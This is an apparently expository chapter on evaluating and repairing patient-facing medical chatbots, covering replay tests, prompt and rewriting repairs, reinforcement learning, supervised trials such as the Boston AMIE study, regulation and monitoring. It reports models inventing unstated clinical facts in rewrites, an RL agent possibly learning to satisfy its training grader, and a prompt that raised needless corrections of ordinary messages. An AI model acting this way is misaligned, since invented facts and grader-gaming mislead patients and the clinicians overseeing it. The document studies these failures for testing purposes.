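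New and deleted cases make scores harder to compare over time. JD Health's patients, for example, can ask for their consultations to be removed from future versions of MedRealMM, and the team records removals in a public log. Testers should therefore keep a numbered copy of each version and compare agents only on the same version. They should also run each case several times. The MedRealMM team scored one reply per model and case, and acknowledges that this can hide occasional unsafe answers.

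### What happens when the agent asks a new question

In a replay test, the tester feeds the recorded messages to the agent and grades its replies. Replay is cheap; Munnangi and Savage paid less than $10 per model for replies to 948 questions, and $31 to grade all five models. Every agent also receives the same words, so the comparison is fairer than with raw logs. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the share rated high-risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question but could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it. Users may have asked riskier questions as they came to trust the chatbot. Replaying the same opening messages to every version would remove that difference in questions.

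Replay's main weakness is that the record holds no answer to a question the original doctor never asked. Suppose the man in the kitchen posted his vague message on a forum, a doctor listed some warning signs, and he replied "cheers, not been sick so far". In the replay, the agent instead asks whether he takes a blood thinner. The next recorded message is still "cheers, not been sick so far", as if he had ignored the question, so an agent that asks does no better than one that never asks.

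ThReadMed-QA works this way, and all five models did worse as the threads went on. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn. The models might have been misled by their own earlier errors, or the later questions might have been harder. To find out, Munnangi and Savage ran the threads again with the doctors' replies in place of each model's earlier ones. The scores are out of 100:

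| Model | First reply | Third reply | Third reply, after doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

For GPT-5, the fall splits like this:

$$75.2 - 59.0 = \underbrace{(75.2 - 50.0)}_{\text{remains after doctors' replies: } 25.2} + \underbrace{(50.0 - 59.0)}_{\text{effect of its own replies: } -9.0}$$

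When a doctor's replies replaced GPT-5's own, its score fell by another 9 points. The score should have risen if GPT-5's own errors had caused the initial decline. GPT-4o and Llama also did worse with the doctor's replies. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, recovering less than 4 of the 25 points it had lost. Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder questions were the main cause of the initial decline.

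This result also casts doubt on their claim that errors compound. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong reply, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. But some threads are harder than others, and a hard thread would produce several wrong replies even if none of them caused the next.

Later messages may be harder for reasons other than medical difficulty, though. Some are little more than a thank-you, but if the doctor added a warning in reply, the model had to add the same warning to get full marks. The doctors' replies were also short, averaging 62 words against GPT-5's 386, so they left the model less to build on. The substitution separates the effect of a model's own earlier replies from everything else that changes later in a thread, including the difficulty of the questions.

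MedRealMM avoids the problem of missing answers by grading a single reply from the tested model, which the patient never has to answer. One language model looks for points where the doctor had to do real clinical work, and another checks that the patient's photos are relevant there. The benchmark keeps one point per consultation and gives the tested model everything up to it. Physicians reviewed 200 of these points and rejected one. Where the next step was to take the patient's history, the original doctors scored about 70 and every model scored below 50.

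The drawback, as with HealthBench, is that the test stops before the patient answers. A human doctor also asked all the earlier questions, so even an agent that would have asked poor questions starts with the information the doctor gathered. Logs from another agent have a similar problem, because what patients reveal depends on who interviews them.

Testers can fill some of the gaps. For portal messages, the patient's chart may list the apixaban even if nobody asked about it. Testers can also prepare answers to common questions in advance. *MedConsultBench* (2026) uses 35,792 real online consultations to estimate what doctors would ask next and to put patients' replies into a standard form. If no record contains an answer that would change the disposition, a clinician can write two versions of the case, one in which the man takes a blood thinner and one in which he doesn't, and the agent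 should handle both. These cases are partly invented, so their results should be reported in a separate column.

The tester should also report how often each agent asked something the record could not answer. If one agent did so in 40% of cases and another in 5%, their replay scores are not comparable, because the test cut short far more of the first agent's consultations.

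## Repairing the failures and testing again

When a test finds faults in a clinical agent, the developer can change the agent's instructions, restate the patient's message before the model answers it, make the agent ask for missing facts, or retrain the model. Researchers have measured all four repairs, and most fixed one fault but made something else worse, often the handling of clear messages.

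### Changing the instructions

A new instruction takes little work to try. Singh and colleagues, who retold exam cases in one clinical and two patient voices, tested three prompts. One asked the models to reason step by step, another told them to ignore the patient's language style, health literacy and cultural framing, and the third combined the two. The table also includes their attempts to restate the patient's account. The averages leave out one of the 12 models because it could not do the restating, so the starting gap is 9.8 points instead of 9.6.

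| Repair | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's manner | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both instructions | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Fixed form plus reasoning agent and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

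Step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate with every voice but barely narrowed the gap between the clinical voice and the patient voices. The instruction to ignore the patient's manner narrowed the gap slightly, but only because the models did worse with the clinical voice. Combining the two removed about a fifth of the gap. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so a better one may exist.

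Step-by-step reasoning often made performance worse on the difficult consultations in CPB-Bench. Li and colleagues tested it alongside three other prompts: a list of the four faults to avoid, an instruction to assess the patient's statement for risks before replying, and an instruction to draft a reply and then review it. They also ran every prompt on 352 ordinary dialogues, in which the patient said nothing contradictory, false or resistant, and counted needless corrections. Each cell shows failures in the 692 difficult dialogues, then needless corrections in the ordinary ones.

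| Model | No repair | Step by step | List of faults | Assess first | Review draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 / 3 | 40 / 7 | 1 / 45 | 8 / 22 | 28 / 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 / 2 | 15 / 4 | 3 / 25 | 6 / 15 | 11 / 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 5 / 23 | 8 / 17 | 13 / 11 |
| GPT-5 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 11 / 8 | 6 / 2 |

These counts come from the model judge, so GPT-4 starts at 30 failures rather than the 22 that people confirmed. The judge made enough mistakes that small differences, such as most of those for GPT-5, mean little.

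Step-by-step reasoning raised the number of failures in 8 of the 11 models tested. More reasoning can help with exam questions because they supply all the facts. When a patient's account is contradictory, the model needs to ask the patient about it, and longer reasoning may instead lead it to accept one of the two versions.

The list of faults nearly eliminated GPT-4's failures, from 4.3% of difficult dialogues to 0.1%, but raised its needless corrections from 0.9% of ordinary dialogues to 12.8%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common difficult messages are. If they make up a share $d$ of all messages, and one failure costs as much as $w$ needless corrections, the list is worth using when

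$$w \cdot d \cdot \frac{30-1}{692} > (1-d) \cdot \frac{45-3}{352}$$

If 5% of messages are difficult, a failure would have to be at least 54 times as harmful as a needless correction. If 20% are, it would have to be about 11 times as harmful. A missed emergency may well be 54 times as harmful, but many of the benchmark's failures are milder, such as not asking whether millet porridge counts as food. The list also names exactly the four faults that the benchmark scores, so the result shows that GPT-4 can follow a list, but not that it would avoid a fault the list leaves out.

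### Restating the patient's account

The most effective repair that Singh and colleagues tried uses two calls to the same model. In the first call, the model rewrites the patient's account as a short third-person vignette. They prompt it to keep every symptom, number and medicine, to drop money worries, family pressures, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. In the second call, the model answers the question from the vignette without seeing the original account.

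Rewriting halved the gap, mostly by improving answers to the patient versions. In the forgetful shopkeeper case, only 2 of 11 models had correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from either patient version. After rewriting, 8 did so from the cultural version and 5 from the socioeconomic one. Some of the gain came from including the original exam question in the second call, because many of the patient versions had replaced it with something vaguer. Where both patient versions already contained that question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the other cases.

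Rewriting also turned about a fifth of the models' correct answers to the patient voices into wrong ones. It added false details too, although the prompt forbade additions. In 34% of the rewrites of patient versions, there was a numeric age that the patient had not given, typically about 8 years off. Invented vital signs, lab values or doses appeared in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones, compared with 8% of the clinical ones. The rate of invention ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. In a sample audited by a model judge, each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

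Many additions were stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which could be especially dangerous in a clinical agent. The man who hit his head in the kitchen doesn't mention medicines in his vague message. Suppose the rewrite adds "He takes no regular medications". The answering model then receives a history that appears complete, with nothing to prompt a question about blood thinners. The exam cases could not reveal this problem because they contain the decisive facts. Testers should therefore also run the rewriting step on incomplete messages and check that it doesn't fill in what the patient left out.

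The rewrites also lost facts, keeping 96% of them in the clinical versions but 84% and 81% in the two patient versions. After the researchers accounted for these losses, the remaining gap between the patient and clinical versions disappeared in the audited sample. No clinician checked the audit, but it suggests that rewrites that keep more facts would narrow the gap further.

Replacing the vignette with a fixed form, with fields such as symptoms, test results and medicines, closed a similar share of the gap. But the form was 7.1 points less accurate than the rewrite across the three voices, and it did worse with all 11 models. It kept only 72–80% of the facts and had no field for home remedies or exposures, so a more complete form might do better. Adding a reasoning agent and tools such as clinical risk scores lowered accuracy further. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose this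 last design, which had the smallest gap in the table but the worst accuracy in every voice.

After rewriting, only 23% of the answers from the excluded model, a medical version of Llama 3, were readable, and its overall accuracy fell by 37.9 points. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to state only values found in the original. A simple program could enforce much of the second rule by checking that every number in the rewrite appears in the patient's message. Singh and colleagues did not test giving the answering model both the rewrite and the original.

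### Asking for what the patient left out

Rephrasing a patient's message cannot add facts the patient left out. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) compared rephrasing with asking for missing facts on 1,034 synthetic cases, after hiding about half of each patient's symptoms. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered the incomplete message directly, after rephrasing it, or after receiving extra facts from a separate agent. That agent used a map of symptoms and diseases to list the possible diagnoses, then asked about the symptom that would best distinguish them.

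The models named the exact diagnosis in 57.7–71.1% of cases when questions supplied the extra facts, and in 0.6–11.0% when they answered directly or rephrased. The low figures exaggerate the problem, since always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%. Scoring by broader groups of related diagnoses is fairer, and it gave 78.8–80.6% with questions and 27.2–45.9% without.

The simulated patients also answered every question correctly from the full record. With the agent's help, all five models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 90.6–90.9% of cases. Because the models are so different, these similar results suggest that their accuracy came mostly from the questioning agent. The agent abstained in 35 cases, which the researchers counted as wrong.

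Real people may ignore an agent's questions, as Google researchers found when they built a chatbot designed to ask for context before answering. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 33 people discussed their own health questions with a series of prototypes while a researcher interviewed them. Eight of the first ten preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering. In the next round, the chatbot's answers were longer and sometimes had questions in the middle, and only 1 of 10 people answered any of the questions directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The team then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

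In the final experiment, 130 US adults used this context-seeking agent and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order, without knowing which was which, to explore a health question of their own. Among the conversations that participants shared, the first reply contained at least one question in 96% of those with the context-seeking agent and 10% of those with Gemini. Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted an average of 5.0 turns with the context-seeking agent and 3.3 with Gemini. Participants found the context-seeking agent more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would choose next time.

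The new layout may explain some of the difference, because Gemini did not have the second column. Sayres and colleagues also measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the advice was correct, and the Oxford experiment showed that the two can differ widely.

Breda and colleagues' study of Fitbit users, which included a variant of the same agent, provides better evidence on accuracy. Versions that chose their own questions listed the right diagnosis among their top five in 72.1% of cases, compared with 77.5% for versions built around the standard questions doctors learn in training. The difference was not statistically significant, so a clinic could reasonably start with a fixed list of questions, which is much easier to audit than questions a model chooses itself.

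### Training agents to ask better questions

A developer can train the model to ask questions itself instead of adding them from outside. In reinforcement learning, the model holds many practice conversations, a grader gives each a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely.

The largest recent attempt comes from Google. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on more than 57,000 simulated cases, some with patients who withhold facts or play down their symptoms. One woman has swollen lips and mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names it, lisinopril, only if the agent asks exactly which drug she takes, and lisinopril can cause this kind of swelling. On 200 new cases with difficult patients, the results were:

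| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something unsafe for this patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triaged | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The agent asked better questions, but it did not under-triage less often. With only 8 or 9 such errors in 200 cases, the test could not have detected a modest improvement. The test patients and grading rubric also came from the same system used in training, so the agent may partly have learned to score well on that rubric. On AgentClinic, which was not used in training, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

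In 97 blinded comparisons, clinicians preferred the trained agent 87.6% of the time. But cancer specialists who reviewed other conversations complained that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a patient. The reward penalised conversations longer than 30 turns, which may have encouraged this.

A badly chosen reward can make questioning worse. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on three simplified tasks for which they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions. Their reward was

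$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \left(H_{t-1} - H_t\right)$$

where $U$ is the value of the final decision, $n$ is the number of questions and $H_t$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the patient's condition after question $t$. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the outcome and the cost of asking count. A positive $\lambda$ gives the model credit for informative questions. In a task about chest and abdominal pain, the results, scored without that credit, were:

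| Training | Overall score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

The best possible strategy asks about 3.9 questions. Training on outcomes alone raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and handled dangerous cases less well. This test had only two high-risk cases, but the same thing happened in a medication-refill task with seven, where the overall score rose from 0.318 to 0.431 and the high-risk score fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Too much credit led the model to ask too many questions. In a task about drug doses, a model with $\lambda = 0.2$ asked 4.1 questions per case when about 3 would have been best, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's.

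The credit for asking a question depends on how unsure the agent is, not on how dangerous a wrong guess would be. If there is a 20% chance that the man in the kitchen takes a blood thinner, the uncertainty is $-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.50$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, asking about it earns a credit of 0.05, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking. If the chance is only 2%, the credit falls to about 0.01, which is less than the penalty. The developer therefore has to account for the danger in $U$.

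Other teams use similar methods. *ATPO* (2026) describes ProMed, which rewards each question for the clinical information it adds. *Note2Chat* (2026) builds its practice conversations from the hospital notes of 4,972 patients. Because clinicians wrote those notes, training on them may teach a model what to ask but not how to understand the way patients answer.

### Testing the repaired agent

Before the repair begins, the tester should divide the cases by patient into a practice set, which the developer may study, and a locked set, which nobody working on the repair sees. The locked set should also include at least one kind of fault that the developer has not been told about, such as an incidental word that suggests the wrong diagnosis. If the agent improves only on the faults the developer knew about, it has probably learned to handle those faults rather than unclear language in general.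 If the agent was trained on simulated patients, the retest needs a different simulator and preferably a different grader.

The old and new versions then answer each of the same locked cases several times, and their answers are graded with the same instructions. McNemar's test can show whether the new version fixed more cases than it broke. If the repair includes a rewriting step, a sample of the rewrites needs the same fact-by-fact audit as those in a perturbation test.

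The locked set should include ordinary messages as well as difficult ones. Some of the ordinary messages should contain nothing to correct, and others should be untidy but complete, like the kitchen message that mentions apixaban. Roughly 280 ordinary messages per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in needless corrections from 1% to 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take more than 750. These numbers can be somewhat smaller if both versions answer the same messages. Clinicians should decide before the test how large a rise they would accept.

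Results should appear separately for each kind of speaker, as in this invented example:

| Kind of message | Cases | Wrong before repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording | 300 | 30 (10%) | 36 (12%) |
| Slang and typos | 300 | 75 (25%) | 48 (16%) |
| English as a second language | 100 | 24 (24%) | 27 (27%) |
| All | 700 | 129 (18%) | 111 (16%) |

The overall error rate falls, but only people who write in slang benefit. The gap between slang and clinical wording shrinks by 11 points, but 2 of those points come from more errors on clinical wording. The rise in errors among second-language speakers could easily be due to chance, so the tester needs more of their messages before approving the repair for them. Small groups are a common problem here. With 1,000 questions in each voice, Singh and colleagues could measure the change in one model's gap to within about 3 points.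 With 100, the margin would be about 9 points, nearly as large as the gap. High-risk cases also need their own row.

If the repair fails, the developer will want to read the cases that went wrong. Once read, those cases belong in the practice set, and the tester has to replace them with new ones before the next attempt.

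## Trying the agent with real patients under supervision

An agent that passes the locked tests has so far answered only recorded or simulated patients. Real patients misread advice, lose their internet connection or give up halfway, and old messages can't reproduce that. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a Chinese chatbot called P&P Care through 1,200 simulated consultations and found no unsafe or invented statements. They then tried it with 20 patients in Beijing, 12 of whom wanted to speak instead of type. In a second pilot, poor connections meant that only 4 of 10 consultations in mountainous areas were completed. More simulated consultations would not have exposed these problems, which the team addressed by adding speech recognition and offline functions before starting a larger trial.

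### Four stages of live testing

A cautious developer gives the agent more influence over patients in steps:

| Stage | What the patient receives | Who can catch a mistake | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Usual care; the agent's replies stay hidden | Staff, who decide without the agent | How patients react to the agent |
| Supervised conversations | The agent's replies, while a clinician watches | The clinician, during the chat | What happens when nobody is watching |
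| Limited release | The agent's replies, for certain patients or problems | A clinician who reads the transcript soon afterwards | Rare harms, and other kinds of patient |
| General release | The agent's replies | Patients, staff and whoever monitors the logs | Harms that nobody reports or looks for |

In silent running, the agent reads each message as it arrives and drafts a hidden reply, while staff deal with the patient as usual. Researchers have not filtered the messages, so they include the rambling and half-finished ones. Clinicians then read the cases in which the agent and the staff chose different dispositions, and a random sample of those in which they agreed, since both can be wrong. Someone should also promptly check any reply that recommends emergency care, because it would be hard to justify leaving a correct warning unread.

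Silent running has the same main weakness as a replay test, which is that the agent gets an answer to its question only if a nurse happens to ask the same thing. The clinic has to let the agent talk to patients to see what it does with their answers.

### The Boston study

The most closely watched example of the second stage is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE, Google's agent for taking medical histories. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of about 40,000 patients, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

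| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
| Patients who signed the form and started the chat | 114 |
| Patients who completed the chat | 100 |
| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 |

Of the 14 who started but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five ran into system failures, and two turned out to be ineligible. Recruitment was slow, and the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50 midway.

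One of seven physicians watched each chat through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, including the transcripts, then continued without changing the protocol. A clinic could copy this arrangement on a small scale, but a doctor would have to watch every chat from start to finish.

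Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians read the patients' records and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (reported as 75%) and in its top seven in 88 (90%).

These figures could somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference answer rested on a doctor's judgment, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which may have influenced them. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher in those cases, but it was also high in the 46 with a confirming test, so any such influence can't explain most of the result.

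Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patients and reading both their records and AMIE's transcript. Patients and doctors never saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the study did not test the effects of following them.

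### What zero safety stops can show

The supervisors did not stop any of the 98 conversations. By the same formula that sets the size of a test for rare failures, this result is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same upper limit.

Even that figure combines two versions of AMIE. After 50 encounters, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become slow. Each version had zero stops in about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a stop rate of up to 6%.

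Stops are also much rarer than mistakes. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, which draws on that version, reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. Six in 98 is about 6%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 13%.

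The March preprint describes only three such remarks, but two concern urgency. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming. Without supervision, the patients would have missed the first two remarks, and a tester who counted only stops would have recorded all three conversations as successes.

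Some harm appears only after the chat. Hits Radio reported that one doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. Supervised trials should therefore define stops, corrections and later harm before the first patient logs in, and count each separately.

The study's largest gap is that it provides almost no evidence on under-triage, the error that matters most in an agent that patients consult first. The clinic's triage staff had already removed patients who needed emergency care, and nobody in the study went on to need it. If a nurse had asked the man from the kitchen about his medicines, he would have been sent to hospital before he could talk to AMIE.

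### Who was missing

The Boston patients probably wrote clearer messages than the general public would. All of them had English recorded as their primary language, an account on the clinic's patient portal, and a single main complaint. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could see the screen, which ruled out anyone typing on a phone. Just over half (55%) said they were extremely confident filling out medical forms alone. At most 44 of the 98 patients reported less confidence, and with zero stops in a group that small, the true rate of stops could still be about 7%.

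Most participants who gave their age were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. The supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long lists of medicines and more complicated histories. All the patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues suggest may have kept them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. It may also have made them write more carefully.

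The two patients who turned out to be ineligible are especially relevant to unclear language. Each had booked an appointment for one thing but wanted to discuss another, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The study had good reasons to exclude both, since the ethics board did not allow pregnant participants and AMIE's developers had not validated it for psychiatric problems. But false or partial reasons for a visit are a common source of ambiguity, and the study removed these conversations from its analysis as soon as the real reason came out.

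A later trial could reserve places for people likely to have difficulty, such as those who have trouble with medical forms, speak another language at home or use only a phone. It could also let patients speak to the agent, as in *PCP-Bot*, Rao, Chen and colleagues' feasibility study of a voice chatbot that helps patients prepare for primary care visits. Speech removes typing errors but introduces transcription errors, so the agent would need new perturbation tests.

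### Larger trials

Studies with comparison groups have been much larger, but they mostly measure convenience and preparation rather than safety. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions of an agent that follows a set sequence of preparation steps. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 US adults, held between November 2025 and May 2026.

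After the conversation, 73.8% of survey respondents who had used the structured agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Clinicians who did not know the study design rated 67.2% of the agent's conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary chatbot, and found both similarly safe. Patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so here too a satisfaction survey could not have replaced clinical review.

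Those safety ratings may leave out many of the people who had the most trouble. Of the 5,960 people randomized, 1,656 started using an agent. Among the conversations in the analysis, 42% stopped before the end of the preparation, and clinicians reviewed only a sample of the completed ones. Some users surely left because they were busy, but others may have left because the agent misunderstood them. In a trial of unclear language, reviewers should also read a random sample of abandoned conversations.

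In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients while they wait for a specialist consultation, with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The participants were a less privileged group. About 15% had no more than primary schooling, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. Some 22% were there on behalf of a patient. Some participants used PreA alone, some used it with staff help, and the rest did not use it.

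Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA by themselves, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes without it. The reduction held across levels of education and income, and help from staff made no detectable difference. The trial shows that patients can use PreA without a helper, and it is encouraging evidence that people with little schooling can use such an agent. Tao and colleagues say the result confirms that PreA can operate autonomously, but a specialist saw every patient soon after the chat, so the trial did not test whether the agent is safe without a doctor.

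The main trial of P&P Care was of similar size, with 2,113 participants in 11 provinces, 59% of them rural. It compared people who watched short tutorials before using the chatbot with people who didn't. The tutorial group showed a better understanding of their health needs in the conversation, scoring 2.95 against 2.34. Rural participants gained less than urban ones. Reviewers again found no unsafe or invented statements, in 21,202 turns of conversation. That is so many fewer than in Boston that the two teams probably counted different things. The trial had no usual-care group, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to let researchers record their consultations. It therefore can't show whether patients were better off with the chatbot.

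*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the protocol for a review of such trials, warns that they often compare an engaging chatbot with a minimal control, such as a little educational material. In the PreA trial, specialists rated PreA's report 3.69 for usefulness and the control report 1.73, but the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. A fairer comparison would have been a short questionnaire for patients to fill in while they waited.

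Doctors who treat patients in both groups can also carry habits from one to the other. After reading a detailed PreA report for one patient, a specialist may ask the next patient better questions, even without a report. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reduced this risk by randomizing clinicians instead of patients. Its AI advised the clinicians, but the same design would work for a patient-facing agent.

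The Google study of Fitbit users remains the largest of these live tests. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces the company's next step after Boston, a nationwide randomized study with the US healthcare provider Included Health.

### Moving to a limited release

According to the published Boston study, the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor involved, because a doctor watched every chat and spoke to the patient afterwards.

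A limited release can reduce supervision gradually. Brodeur and colleagues describe several arrangements already in use. A physician must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitors all its responses and contacts the patient if one is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI restricts its agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and has them hand over to nurses.

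The acceptable delay depends on the problem. A correction after 15 minutes would probably reach the man from the kitchen in time, but by then someone having a stroke should already be in an ambulance. Before loosening supervision, the clinic should set the longest safe delay for each kind of complaint and measure how often reviewers meet it, including at night. It should also decide what correction rate it can accept. If supervisors are still adding safety advice to one conversation in twenty, the agent isn't ready to work without them.

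### What regulators ask for

Legal requirements depend largely on what the developer says the agent is for. In the United States and the European Union, software intended to diagnose a particular patient or guide their treatment generally counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if its users are health professionals, so an agent that advises patients can't rely on that exemption.

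The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no standard number of patients for a clinical trial. For devices that could cause serious harm if used incorrectly, its 2016 human factors guidance recommends having at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of exposing a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 14% chance of exposing one that affects one in a hundred. Such a test can reveal that people with low literacy misread the agent's advice, if the developer treats them as a separate group, but it is too small to establish that missed emergencies are rare.

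The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation before a device goes on sale and a system for monitoring it afterwards. In the US, manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. These rules predate chatbots built on language models, and neither the FDA guidance nor the EU regulation specifically calls for tests with slang or ambiguous messages. A developer should ask the regulator how the current rules apply before designing a trial, since a study that omits a required user group may have to be repeated.

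### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has to continue after release because the agent, its users and their illnesses all change. In the Boston study, for example, the model changed halfway through. A new model, prompt or connection to patient records should count as a new version and go through the locked tests and a short silent run before it reaches patients.

A clinic that relies on complaints alone will miss many errors, because patients who receive bad advice often have no way of knowing it. It can also use three other sources: a random sample of conversations for clinicians to read, conversations with warning signs such as a patient leaving straight after a question, and later records of emergency visits or repeat contacts. The later records are the most useful for finding under-triage that looked reasonable at the time, but they leave out patients who go to another hospital, so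 the clinic may need to contact some patients directly.

The clinic should decide in advance when to pause the agent. For example, it might tolerate under-triage in 0.5% of conversations and have clinicians read a random 300 each month. At that rate, they would find five or more cases in only about 2% of months, so five is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate rose to 2%, they would find at least five in about 72% of months, but a smaller rise could go unnoticed for much longer. A death or serious injury should therefore trigger an immediate review, whatever the monthly count.

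### Turning incidents into test cases

When something goes wrong, the team should first save the whole conversation, the model version, its instructions and any tool calls, because an update may make the failure impossible to reproduce. A clinician then finds the first reply that should have been different and writes a reference answer based on what the agent knew or could have asked at that point.

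Suppose the man from the kitchen tells the agent he is "not on anything really, just the heart tablet". The agent advises rest, and that night he is in hospital with a bleed inside the skull. The first mistake was failing to ask which tablet he meant. The team could write these cases, keeping the rest of his message the same:

| What he says about medicines | Right response |
|---|---|
| "not on anything really, just the heart tablet" | Ask which tablet, and say to go to hospital now if it is a blood thinner |
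| "just the heart tablet, apixiban" | Send him to the emergency department |
| "just the heart tablet, bisoprolol, nothing else" | Advise rest with someone watching, and list the warning signs |
| "not on anything at all" | Advise rest with someone watching, and list the warning signs |

Bisoprolol slows the heart and does not thin the blood. The last two cases catch an agent that sends everyone to hospital. The team should run each case several times on the old version of the agent to confirm that the test catches the fault. The team then adds the original incident to the practice set and similar incidents from other patients to the locked set.

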